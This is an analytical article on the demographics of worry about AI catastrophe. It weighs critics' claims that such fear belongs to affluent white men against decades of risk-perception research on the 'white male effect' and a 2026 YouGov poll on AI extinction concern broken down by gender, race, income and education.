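# Who worries about AI catastrophe: demographic and cross-national evidence

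## The critics' claim and what would test it

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death. It is one kind of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as an outcome that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk voiced such fears about AI in the 2010s. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

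Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe have often said that the people who fear it are mostly affluent white men in the West, and that they fear it because they have little else to fear. This is partly a political argument about whose problems get attention. It is also a factual claim about who worries, which anyone can check with opinion polls and lists of names. The claim varies, because the critics are not all talking about the same people.

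### What the critics said

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI and then worked at Microsoft Research, made the best-known version of this claim in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times in June 2016. She called the warnings of Musk and Bostrom "hand-wringing" and a distraction from the racism and sexism that companies were already building into their systems. She wrote that "the loudest voices debating the potential dangers of superintelligence are affluent white men". She suggested that for them the biggest threat was perhaps a machine that took over as "apex predator", but that people who already faced bias had nearer threats.

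Crawford wrote only about the prominent people who worry, and said that they are rich white men. In its summary a few lines above the quotation, Boing Boing describes her as asking why "rich white guys" act as if the big risk were machines that subjugate the human race. That reverses her claim by implying that rich white men in general worry. Neither claim is about how many other people worry.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Slate in 2023 that AI already harms low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. Waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged, she said, implies that present harms "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world". Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes the interview at length. Her argument is about which threats count, so it would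 stand even if the whole world feared extinction. She was sharper about Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI and had said on CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Google had dismissed Gebru after a dispute over a paper on AI's harms. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Whittaker paraphrased Hinton's remark as "Those aren't existential to me" and described it as the view of a millionaire whom only a superintelligent machine could dislodge.

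Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, made the broadest version of the claim. In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), she said the race, gender and income of "Doomer or existentialist people" did not surprise her. She argued that they have enough money, or are white enough or male enough, to escape structural inequality, so they see AI setting off a nuclear weapon as the world's biggest problem. She did not restrict the claim to spokesmen or signatories, so read literally it applies to everyone who worries about AI catastrophe.

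In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019), Syed Mustafa Ali of the Open University uses "White Crisis" for the anxiety that arises among white people when others contest their dominance. He suggests that talk of existential risk from AI is a strategy, possibly only a rhetorical one, for keeping that dominance. He calls the community around these ideas "hegemonically white, male, and Western" and says that demographic evidence can demonstrate this. The article itself offers little evidence, mostly references to earlier work, plus a magazine photograph of six would-be guardians of the Earth, all white Europeans, two of them women. Ali is describing a community of thinkers, but if the fear of AI catastrophe expresses a white anxiety, members of the public who are not white should feel it less.

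*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) is more careful about whom it criticises. It says that the "central spokespersons" of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, come from the technology industry and the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good) and are too alike to represent all humanity. As support, it cites a Time article's sketch of the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties, and 2021 figures showing that the American science and engineering workforce was nearly three-quarters male and close to two-thirds white. Neither is a measurement of people who worry about AI. In the University of Washington's press release, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Nancy Jecker says that most people in the industry need not fear that a sexist or ableist algorithm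 will refuse them a job or a loan, and that this standpoint shapes their ethical judgements.

Other critics contrast rich and poor countries. Payal Arora, an anthropologist of digital life at Utrecht University, reports that she found "excitement, not fear" during two decades of fieldwork in places such as Brazilian favelas and Indian classrooms. In *A Tech-Optimist Global South*, she writes that "pessimism is a privilege for those who can afford to despair." That is a claim about how common worry is, although it concerns digital technology in general rather than extinction. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, object instead to the research agenda. They argue that researchers and funders in rich countries choose which risks to study, while autonomous weapons, the loss of outsourced jobs and electronic waste already threaten people in poorer countries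 with harms of equal moral weight.

In 2026 much of the criticism has shifted its target from white men to executives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, attacks company heads who grow rich while the public argues about apocalypse, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea of AI apocalypse a story that the AI industry has imposed. Some critics make the "distraction" argument without mentioning demographics. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm* (2024), Alex Hanna and Emily Bender base their argument on wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination, and on their view that machines destroying humanity is a fantasy, so findings about who fears AI catastrophe would neither support nor weaken it.

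### Who believes it and whether it is true

The demographics of the people who hold a belief do not show whether it is true. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about AI risk, reconstructs one speaker's argument that talk of existential risk reflects male status anxiety and not an objective assessment. The speaker reasons that prominent men in science are used to being the smartest people in the room and that a smarter machine threatens their standing. These premises may well be right about some people, but the conclusion does not follow, because a man can be anxious about his status and also right about the machine. Evidence about how AI systems behave as they grow more capable, and whether people can control them, would settle whether the risk is real.

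If most women in Lagos and Jakarta feared AI catastrophe, that would not make one more likely either, especially if they had all heard of it from the same few people, because people who defer to one expert add very little to what the expert knew. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*, suspected a similar influence in American polls, and attributed the high levels of concern to "big names" who kept repeating the warning.

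Demographics can legitimately help decide how hard to check an argument. Jecker and colleagues point out that people of similar background may miss things outsiders would notice, and that a view nobody around them challenges starts to seem natural. This is a good reason to bring in outsiders, but it doesn't justify skipping the argument. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, written for the Indian outlet Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma (2026), for example, allow that Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic may have self-serving reasons for wanting to slow AI down, but still warn that dismissing the danger "can be catastrophic".

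### Three statements that evidence could contradict

Critics in this debate seldom say what would change their minds. Silva and Oduro (2026) are an exception. In *Whose Safety?*, they argue that the field of AI safety leaves anti-Black racism out of its idea of catastrophe. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, and they stated which results would count against each of their expectations, all of which held. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Some of that gap comes from the classification rule, which put each paper in a single class and defined research on discrimination as ethics and research on misuse and loss of control as safety. The rule less easily explains their finding that only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in safety terms. These results describe what the field publishes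 and don't show who worries about AI.

The claim about worriers can have the same treatment. It splits into a statement about prevalence, one about salience and one about composition.

The claim about prevalence, the share of a group that holds a view, is that worry about AI catastrophe is rare outside the circle of affluent white men in the West. Chowdhury's and Arora's remarks suggest this, but Crawford's does not. Surveys would count against the claim if they showed that women, Black and Hispanic Americans, people on low incomes, or Indians and Nigerians worry about as often as affluent white men, and would count heavily against it if these groups worry more. Research on other hazards gives some reason to expect that they worry more, because white men on average rate many dangers as less risky than everyone else does, a pattern called the "white male effect". Surveys showing that these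 groups worry much less than affluent white men would support the critics.

A national total can test whether worry is confined to a small elite, even without a breakdown by group. Suppose that affluent white men are a tenth of a country's adults, and that 40% of all adults worry. If every affluent white man worried, they would account for 10 of those 40 percentage points. The other 30 would have to come from the remaining 90% of adults, so at least a third of them would worry. Breakdowns by group are needed only to show who worries more.

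A critic faced with such a result can still argue, as Ball does, that the industry taught the public to be afraid. This may be true, but it is a claim about where the fear came from, and anyone who makes it accepts that ordinary people are afraid.

Salience is how readily people raise an issue unprompted or rank it above others. The salience statement is that other people may agree that AI catastrophe is worrying when a pollster brings it up, but they do not put it first. This fits Whittaker's and Singh and Vale's complaints better than the prevalence statement does. To contradict it, a survey would have to find women, poorer people or people outside the West naming AI catastrophe as their top concern as often as affluent white men do. If hardly anybody in any group ranks it first, the statement is true of the other groups, but it is also true of affluent white men. The critics would then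 be right that the public has more pressing concerns, but wrong to attribute the difference to race, sex or money.

The claim about composition, the make-up of those who hold or voice a view, is that the public advocates come from the group. These advocates are the people who sign warnings, run campaigns and work on preventing catastrophe. Crawford and Jecker and colleagues make this claim. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) summarises a version that critics direct at researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In this version, the researchers are mostly "highly-educated white men from relatively affluent neo-atheist/secular backgrounds". Lists of signatories and staff with a broad mix of people would count against the claim about composition.

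How broad a group the advocates are depends on whom they are compared with. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes AI research as a whole as dominated by White and Asian, English-speaking men, so a petition that circulates among AI researchers will mostly carry the names of such men, whatever its subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It is a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts gives judgements over several rounds, and its 272 experts work on many kinds of AI risk, from opaque systems to failures of governance. Of those who gave their gender, 68% were men and 26% women. Of those who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe and two people were in Africa. A warning letter with 70% male signatories would therefore be quite ordinary for its field, though unrepresentative of humanity. Comparing the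 signatories with the general population shows whether they resemble the public on whose behalf they speak, while comparing them with the field shows whether fear of catastrophe in particular is more common among men.

### How worry can be even and a campaign lopsided

A campaign's demographic makeup is much weaker evidence than it seems of how common worry is in each group. In an invented population of 100 men and 100 women, 45 of the men and 46 of the women worry about AI catastrophe. If one in 15 of the worried men and one in 46 of the worried women join a campaign, it will have three men and one woman. The campaign will be three-quarters male even though women in the population are slightly more likely to worry.

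With equal numbers of men and women, the male share of the campaign is

$$\frac{w_m j_m}{w_m j_m + w_f j_f}$$

where $w$ is the share of each sex that worries and $j$ is the share of the worried who join. For the men the product is 0.45 × 1/15 = 0.03, and for the women 0.46 × 1/46 = 0.01. An observer who counts heads at the campaign sees only the products. To get back to $w$ the observer needs $j$, and $j$ depends on who has a job in AI, who has the spare time, whom the organisers ask and whose name a newspaper will print. Whittaker's complaint in Fast Company that women's warnings about AI were easier to ignore than Hinton's is really a complaint about this kind of filter.

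A campaign's membership can also hide a real difference in worry between men and women. Suppose 60 of the men and 20 of the women worried, and one in 20 of the worried men joined, compared with three in 20 of the worried women. The campaign would have three members of each sex, even though men were three times as likely to worry.

### How to read the surveys

Prevalence and salience therefore need their own surveys. The best surveys use a probability sample, in which each member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws home addresses at random. Many polls about AI instead use an opt-in panel, a group of people who have signed up to answer questions online, often for small rewards.

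Pollsters correct both kinds by weighting. If women make up 40% of the people who answered but 51% of adults, each woman's answer counts as 51/40, or about 1.28 answers, and each man's as 49/60, or about 0.82. This corrects the mix only on the traits the pollster weights for, usually age, sex, race, education and region. People who volunteer for online surveys may well have used chatbots more than others of the same age and education, and weighting on those traits won't remove that difference.

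Chance also affects survey results. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, the 95% margin of error on a percentage near one half is about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$, or 3 points for a sample of 1,000. Margins are larger in crosstabs, the tables that break a result down by group, because each group has a smaller $n$. The margin is 4.4 points for 500 women and 9 points for 120 Black respondents. The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's figure. With 500 men and 500 women, a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. Weighting usually widens all of these margins. They are also less reliable for opt-in panels, because the formula assumes random selection and weighting may not make up for its absence.

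Crosstabs also usually list men, white people and high earners in separate rows, while the critics' claim concerns people who are all three. An American sample of 1,000 might include 90 affluent white men, with a margin of error of 10 points, so pollsters rarely report their answers separately. The separate rows give indirect evidence about this group, but pooling several polls gives better evidence.

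Careless answers also distort results most for small groups. If 30 people in an opt-in poll click at random, and six land on each of five options for race, those six would make up about 1% of a group with 600 genuine white respondents but a sixth of a group with 30 genuine Asian respondents. A long table of crosstabs can also produce gaps by chance. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test is about 40%. A gap that appears in several polls is more credible than a striking one that appears only once.

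The wording of the question matters at least as much as the sample. Researchers can ask how likely an AI catastrophe is, how worried the respondent is about it, or how important it is to prevent one, and people can reasonably give answers that seem to conflict. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may be very worried, because 2% is a lot for extinction, while someone who puts it at 30% may not worry much because they think nothing can be done. Broader questions, such as whether AI makes people nervous, measure general concern, which could equally be about jobs or scams. "Don't know" answers can also affect comparisons between groups. If 45 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women say they worry, but 5 men and 20 women are unsure, then worry among those with an opinion is 47% for men and 56% for women.

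*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) compares two polls that used the wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed with the statement. In 2024, the Harvard Undergraduate Association polled 273 students, and about 40% agreed. The gap of about 30 points is far larger than chance would produce with random samples of that size, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if mainly an elite held this worry. But the polls took place in different years, and Harvard undergraduates don't represent affluent white men. The statement is also easy to agree with. Respondents only had to agree that the risk should be "a" global priority alongside others, so a voter could say yes while thinking extinction very unlikely and being much more concerned about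 everyday problems such as rent.

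## White men and low risk ratings: four decades of risk-perception research

Psychologists were asking Americans about the dangers of nuclear power, pesticides and cigarettes long before pollsters asked about AI. Dozens of these studies, going back to the 1980s, found that men rate hazards as less serious than women do. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) examined sex and race together and found that white men gave lower risk ratings than everyone else, the first report of the "white male effect". If the effect extends to AI catastrophe, white men should worry about it least.

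### Twenty-five hazards

Interviewers telephoned a random sample of English-speaking Americans between November 1992 and January 1993 and completed 1,512 interviews, with a response rate of 51%. Respondents rated the health risk that each of 25 hazards posed to the American public, from 1 ("almost no health risk") to 4 ("high health risk"). The hazards included street drugs, smoking, car accidents, nuclear waste, ozone depletion, medical X-rays and computer screens. Flynn and colleagues averaged each person's 25 ratings into a hazard index.

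White men averaged 2.8 on the index, white women and nonwhite men 3.1, and nonwhite women 3.3. White men gave significantly lower ratings than either group of women on all 25 hazards, and significantly lower ratings than nonwhite men on 20. Nonwhite men and women differed significantly only on stress. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that women worry more because they bear and raise children, since that should also produce a gap between nonwhite women and nonwhite men. Ignorance of science doesn't explain the gender gap either, because female physical scientists also rated nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues did.

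The nonwhite group had only 214 people, though (113 Black, 58 Hispanic, 28 American Indian and 15 Asian), so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between nonwhite men and women. White men still saw some risk. Their average rating was just below "moderate health risk", and 49% of them rated nuclear waste a high risk.

### The 246 calm men

A group's average can be low because everyone in it rates risks a little lower or because some people rate them much lower. To identify the men most responsible for white men's low average, Flynn and colleagues ranked the 616 white men by hazard index and removed the lowest scorers one at a time until the average of the rest matched that of all the women and nonwhite men, which took 246 removals.

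They then compared these 246 men with the other 1,243 respondents. The 246 were more likely to have a college degree (43% against 26%) and a household income above $50,000 (32% against 21%). More of them were conservative (48% against 33%), but the two groups did not differ in age. The 246 were also more likely to trust government and industry to manage the risks of technology properly (48% against 31%) and to trust the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants (63% against 40%).

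These 246 men fit the demographic profile of the affluent white man whom critics describe, and they were unusually relaxed about technology. Their views were also far from longtermist. When asked about the risks today's technologies impose on future generations, 64% agreed that those generations can take care of themselves, compared with 47% of the other respondents.

Of the 1,243 others in this comparison, 873 were women or nonwhite men, so some of the difference in education and income may just be the difference between white men and the rest of the country. The comparison therefore doesn't show that rich white men gave lower ratings than poor white men. In a separate analysis, Flynn and colleagues controlled for education, income, politics, age and several other traits. The association between being a white man and giving low ratings fell only from 0.33 to 0.31, on a scale where 1 is a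 perfect match, so income and education explain little of the effect.

There is a second problem, with the idea that a distinct group of fearless men exists at all. The procedure would pick out such a group even if there were none. Suppose that ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread among white men and among everyone else, and that the white men's whole curve simply sits lower. Setting aside the lowest fraction $p$ of white men raises the average of the rest by

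$$\frac{\varphi(z_p)}{1-p}$$

standard deviations, where $z_p$ is the cut-off and $\varphi$ the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The association of 0.33 implies a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between white men and everyone else. Closing a gap of that size takes a $p$ of about 0.44. The real figure, 246 of 616, is 0.40. A general tendency among white men would thus produce nearly the same count as a fearless minority.

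Every group also included people who rated risks as low. The cut-off that included 40% of white men included 15% of white women, 16% of nonwhite men and 6% of nonwhite women.

The counts in the manuscript that Flynn and colleagues had in press in June 1994 give a share of 40%, but later papers give smaller ones. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) attributes the 1994 result mainly to 30% of white men, and *the white male* (Gelman, 2005) quotes the same figure from a 1999 paper by Finucane and Slovic. A draft of *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005) says "around one-third". The share depends on the stopping rule, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any of these figures.

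Finucane and colleagues also ran a new national survey. White men again differed from other groups in their risk ratings and in their attitudes to trust and society, but the picture was "more complex than originally thought". For example, according to Kahan and colleagues' draft, Finucane's team found that Asian men resembled white men in how they saw certain risks, and a 2003 study by Palmer found that Taiwanese-American men, like white men, gave low ratings to health and technology risks. The 1994 survey included only eight Asian men, too few to detect this similarity. "Nonwhite" was too coarse a category, and whatever leads white men to give low risk ratings may not be unique to them.

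### Identity-protective cognition

The best-known explanation comes from Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, the published version of the 2005 draft. The study used telephone interviews with 1,844 Americans in 2004, with extra Black respondents to allow comparisons by race. Besides rating risks, people answered 32 questions about their values, which placed them on two scales, one from egalitarian to hierarchical and the other from communitarian to individualistic. The first scale included the statement "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country", which the 246 men with low risk ratings in the 1994 study had been more likely than others to agree with.

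Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to judge evidence about a danger in ways that protect one's standing in a group. People gain esteem from others who share their values, and each group honours particular roles. A warning that an activity is dangerous can lead the state to restrict it and other people to look down on those who do it. A person whose standing depends on the activity therefore has a motive to find the warning weak. He doubts the evidence more readily, and he trusts people who share his values and have the same motive.

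In hierarchical and individualistic circles, men earn respect by holding authority in business and industry, and guns help them fill the roles of protector and provider. These men would therefore be expected to resist claims that industry pollutes or that guns kill. In the survey, 49% of white men were both hierarchical and individualistic, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men. The scepticism of these white men lowers the average risk rating for white men as a whole.

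The 2005 draft gives average concern about environmental risks for each combination of group and outlook. Higher numbers mean more concern.

| | Hierarchical individualist | Hierarchical communitarian | Egalitarian individualist | Egalitarian communitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
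| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

Among hierarchical individualists, white men give far lower risk ratings than everyone else, while among egalitarian communitarians no group differs significantly from any other. Ratings also vary a great deal with outlook among white men, but hardly at all among Black respondents.

Kahan later went further, arguing for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, that the white male effect is really due to hierarchical, individualistic white men, who make up less than a sixth of the population. In the table, however, white men were also significantly less concerned than white women among hierarchical communitarians and among egalitarian individualists. The differences by sex and race vanished only in a regression that adjusted for age, income, education and politics and singled out all hierarchical white men, individualistic or not.

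The study's most persuasive finding is that the pattern changes with the hazard. On guns, hierarchical and individualistic white men were again the least worried, but the most worried were white egalitarian communitarians of both sexes, who saw more danger than Black respondents with the same outlook. When Kahan and colleagues asked whether abortion endangers a woman's health, hierarchical people worried most, and among them white women worried more than white men. Their explanation is that hierarchical women get their standing from motherhood, which abortion seems to belittle. Once the analysis singled out hierarchical women, the difference between the sexes disappeared, but the difference by race remained. The theory does not obviously explain why Black respondents of every outlook worried more about abortion than white men did.

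If this account is right, hierarchical white men should worry more than other people when an activity or regulation threatens their own way of life, so their low ratings of other risks would not reflect a calm temperament. Kahan reported for the Cultural Cognition Project that a later survey showed them worrying more in such cases.

Other researchers have found similar patterns using politics instead of worldviews. McCright and Dunlap, in *Bringing Ideology In* (2013), trace the effect on environmental worry largely to conservative white men. The result held when they controlled for how risky people find things in general, which suggests that these men object to environmental regulation in particular. In Texas, the Texas Politics Project found that the more people believed in a threat to white masculinity, the more they played down COVID-19. All of this evidence is correlational, so researchers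 can show that values and risk ratings go together but can only infer the motive.

### Power, and the places where the effect fails

Flynn and colleagues had suggested a simpler explanation: white men may see the world as safer because they control so much of it and benefit so much from it, while women and nonwhite men have less power and are more exposed. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, vulnerability, and justice in the face of risk*, tested this on a national sample of 1,192. People who saw themselves as vulnerable and thought environmental harms were unjustly distributed rated hazards as riskier, but these beliefs accounted for only part of the differences by race and sex.

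Sweden provides another test, because men and women there are more equal than in the United States. Researchers surveyed 1,472 people across the country in the winter of 2005 and found no significant difference in risk perception between men and women, but people of foreign background perceived higher risks than native Swedes did. The researchers concluded that inequality produces the effect, and that the relevant inequality in Sweden is between ethnic groups.

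This result is less clear when risks are separated by type. Olofsson and Öhman (2015) did this in *Vulnerability, values and heterogeneity*, using two Swedish national surveys from 2005 to 2008. Men rated familiar risks and "dread" risks (those people find catastrophic and uncontrollable) lower than women did, but rated controlled risks higher. An average over all hazards can therefore hide opposite differences between the sexes. Sex still mattered less in Sweden than in the American studies, and its importance varied with the type of risk.

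Even in the United States, the breadth of the effect is open to dispute. Hakes and Viscusi (2004) cite a review by Davidson and Freudenburg in which women rated nuclear power and radioactive waste as riskier than men did, but did not differ significantly from men on other environmental risks. That effect is much narrower than a difference on all 25 hazards.

Local studies disagree too. Marshall (2004), in *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, surveyed people in "Cancer Alley", the heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. White men there gave low ratings, but Black women gave unusually high ones, and these two extremes produced most of the differences by race and sex. Garett Sansom and colleagues found no white male effect at all in Manchester, a Houston neighbourhood where everyone lives close to the same pollution. They interviewed 150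 residents, 28% of them white, according to Texas A&M's *Not black and white*. If half of those were men, the sample included only about 21 white men, and a percentage near 50% for that group would have a margin of error of about 21 points. Sansom's suggestion that shared exposure evens out worry is plausible, but the Manchester sample is too small to establish it, and the Cancer Alley results count against it.

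The newest American data mostly agree with the 1994 pattern. Chisty (2026), in *The Social Distribution of Climate Change Risk Perception*, analysed a 2023 national survey of 5,620 people that measured concern about climate change on a scale from 1 to 4. His model's estimates are 3.27 for Black women and 3.16 for Black men, a gap of 0.11. The implied gap between women and men among everyone else is about 0.30. Flynn and colleagues would have expected the gap to be smaller among Black Americans, although "everyone else" here combines white, Hispanic and Asian respondents. College graduates were more concerned than people without degrees, so education does not reduce concern about every hazard.

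Dariel, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *The racial and ethnic gap in behavioral measures rivals the gender gap*, measured risk tolerance by having 2,468 Americans choose one of nine lotteries with real payoffs. White participants tolerated 9% more risk than Black and Hispanic participants did. Men tolerated more risk than women among white and Hispanic participants but not among Black participants, which is another reason not to treat all nonwhite people as one group. Choosing a gamble differs from judging a danger, but risk aversion may help explain differences between men's and women's views of AI.

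### Carrying the effect over to AI catastrophe

If the white male effect applies unchanged to AI, white men should worry less about AI catastrophe than white women do, and less than Black and Hispanic Americans of either sex. Chowdhury's remark about the race and gender of "Doomer" people, read literally, implies the opposite. The competing explanations lead to more specific predictions, which differ from one another.

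If power explains white men's low risk ratings, worry about AI should fall as people earn more, benefit more from AI, and have more trust in those who run it. Executives and engineers should be among the least worried. The differences might be smaller than for pollution, because wealth lets people live far from a refinery but wouldn't protect them from human extinction.

Whittaker starts from much the same premise, that privileged people are safe from everyday harms, but concludes that they notice only threats that could reach them too. She and the risk researchers could both be right. For example, on a four-point scale of worry, a rich white man might rate biased algorithms 1 and AI catastrophe 2, while a Black woman on a low wage might rate them 4 and 3. She would worry more about catastrophe than he does, but only he would rank it above biased algorithms. A poll that covered only catastrophe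 would show her greater worry but not the difference in ranking.

Identity-protective cognition can predict who will dismiss AI warnings only if we know what those warnings represent to people. According to *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, individualists tend to dismiss technological risks because accepting them would justify restricting commerce and industry. Warnings about AI catastrophe often come with calls to regulate or halt a large industry. If people see the warnings as a case for such restrictions, the theory predicts that hierarchical and individualistic white men will dismiss them, and that the widest gap in concern will be between conservative white men and everyone else.

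But AI could also take away the jobs and authority that give many of these men their standing, in which case they should worry more than others. And people in circles where taking AI risk seriously earns respect would have a motive to believe in it. Critics suspect something similar of the people who sign warnings. Because the theory can accommodate all of these outcomes, it is hard to refute with a poll unless the poll also measures what AI means to respondents.

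This pattern may not carry over to AI. Most of the 25 hazards were things people had lived with for years, and the question was about health, not the survival of humanity. Results for the hazards most similar to AI were mixed. Nuclear power and nuclear waste showed some of the widest gaps between white men and everyone else. Genetically engineered bacteria, a new technology at the time, particularly worried nonwhite respondents. Computer screens showed one of the narrowest gaps, but few people in any group rated them a high risk (8% of white men), which left little room for a difference. The Swedish finding that men gave lower ratings to dread risks is probably a better guide, since an AI catastrophe would be a dread risk.

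The prediction seems weaker for race than for sex. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which reviews earlier surveys, describes race as "an inconsistent predictor" of how people respond to AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected the metaphors people use for AI, found that nonwhite participants, and Black participants in particular, trusted AI more than white participants and were more willing to use it. They were also more likely to compare it to a genie or a god, so their trust did not come from thinking it weak. People can trust a chatbot and still fear a catastrophe. Still, low trust in technology and its managers went with high risk ratings in 1994, and the racial difference in trust is reversed here.

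Finally, a group can have a lower average rating than another and still contain more people who give the top rating. If, for example, 40 of 100 white men rated AI catastrophe 1, 50 rated it 3 and 10 rated it 4, their average would be 2.3. If 15 of 100 other people rated it 1, 80 rated it 3 and 5 rated it 4, their average would be 2.75, yet the white men would be twice as likely to give the top rating. The 1994 results did not show this pattern, since white men were less likely than others to choose "high risk" for every hazard. But "high risk" was a broad category, which more than half of white men chose for cigarettes. Far fewer people reorganise their careers around a danger. If one white man in a thousand felt that strongly, a survey with 616 white men would most likely include at most one of them.

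## Polls on AI and human extinction, by gender, race, income and education

Testing whether the white male effect extends to AI requires a poll that asks specifically about extinction and reports answers by gender, race and income. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,099 adult American citizens how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race". The percentages below come from YouGov's *AI* (2026). Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

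| Group | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat | Not very or not at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,098 | 18 | 27 | 45 | 38 | 18 |
| Men | 533 | 16 | 29 | 45 | 40 | 16 |
| Women | 565 | 20 | 26 | 46 | 35 | 20 |
| White | 722 | 14 | 29 | 43 | 41 | 16 |
| Black | 141 | 25 | 20 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Hispanic | 156 | 27 | 20 | 47 | 28 | 26 |
| Family income under $50,000 | 410 | 22 | 27 | 49 | 32 | 20 |
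| $50,000 to $100,000 | 305 | 14 | 30 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| $100,000 or more | 254 | 15 | 28 | 43 | 46 | 11 |
| No college degree | 711 | 20 | 26 | 46 | 32 | 22 |
| College degree | 387 | 14 | 29 | 43 | 48 | 10 |

In the United States, nearly half of women, of Black and Hispanic respondents, and of low-income people were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction from AI. It is therefore false that this worry is rare in the country except among affluent white men.

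Minorities, women and low earners worry more than White people, men and high earners if only "very concerned" answers are counted, but about as much if "somewhat concerned" answers are included. Black and Hispanic respondents were nearly twice as likely as White respondents to be very concerned, but less likely to be somewhat concerned. The two answers together account for 43% of White, 45% of Black and 47% of Hispanic respondents. Combining them also shrinks the gap between men and women from four points to one.

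### Which gaps could be chance

For a simple random sample of 1,099 people, the margin of error near 50% would be 0.98/√1,099, or 2.96 points. YouGov gives 3.8 points, which is 1.28 times as large. YouGov weighted the responses, counting one respondent as five people and another as a twentieth of a person. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which increases the margin of error by a factor commonly approximated as √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights. Here s is 0.809, which gives a factor of 1.29, so weighting accounts for the whole difference.

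The standard error of a gap between two groups, scaled up by the same factor, is

$$1.28\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p$ is the share of each group that gave the answer and $n$ is the size of the group. For women and men who were very concerned, the shares are 0.20 and 0.16 and the group sizes 565 and 533. The standard error comes to 3.0 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 5.8 points. The gap is only 4 points, so the poll is compatible with no difference between the sexes, and even with slightly more worry among men.

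The figures below are the same sum for other pairs of groups, in percentage points. The first group in each pair was more likely to be "very" concerned and less likely to be "not very" or "not at all" concerned.

| Pair | Gap in "very concerned" | Gap in unconcerned |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 4 ± 5.8 | 5 ± 7.3 |
| Black and White | 11 ± 9.7 | 9 ± 10.9 |
| Hispanic and White | 13 ± 9.5 | 13 ± 10.1 |
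| Under $50,000 and $100,000 or more | 7 ± 7.6 | 14 ± 9.7 |
| No degree and degree | 6 ± 5.8 | 16 ± 7.7 |

The Black-White gap in strong concern is just larger than its margin of error, and the Hispanic-White gap exceeds its margin by more. The income gap is slightly smaller than its margin. The education gap is so close to its margin that rounding, which could move the gap by a point, could put it on either side. The factor of 1.28 is an average for the whole sample, so if the weights vary more among Black and Hispanic respondents than among White ones, the true margins for the racial gaps are wider than those used here.

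Making ten comparisons also increases the likelihood that at least one gap will appear by chance, so a cautious reader might want a gap to be about 1.4 times its margin of error before relying on it. The Hispanic-White gap in strong concern falls just short of that standard, and the Black-White gap falls well short. However, Black and Hispanic respondents gave such similar answers that it is reasonable to combine them. About 26% of the combined group were very concerned, 12 points more than among White respondents, with a margin of error of 7 points. That gap would meet the standard, although the test is a little too generous because the groups were combined after the results were known.

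The best-supported difference in the table is by education. Almost half of graduates said they were unconcerned about extinction, compared with about a third of people without a degree, a gap twice its margin of error. High earners were also more likely to be unconcerned than low earners. This fits the pattern in the 1994 hazard study, in which the white men with the lowest risk ratings had more education and higher incomes than other people. However, Black and Hispanic Americans have lower incomes on average than white Americans and are less likely to have degrees, so the gaps by race, income and education may partly reflect the same difference. Separating them would require a model fitted to the individual answers.

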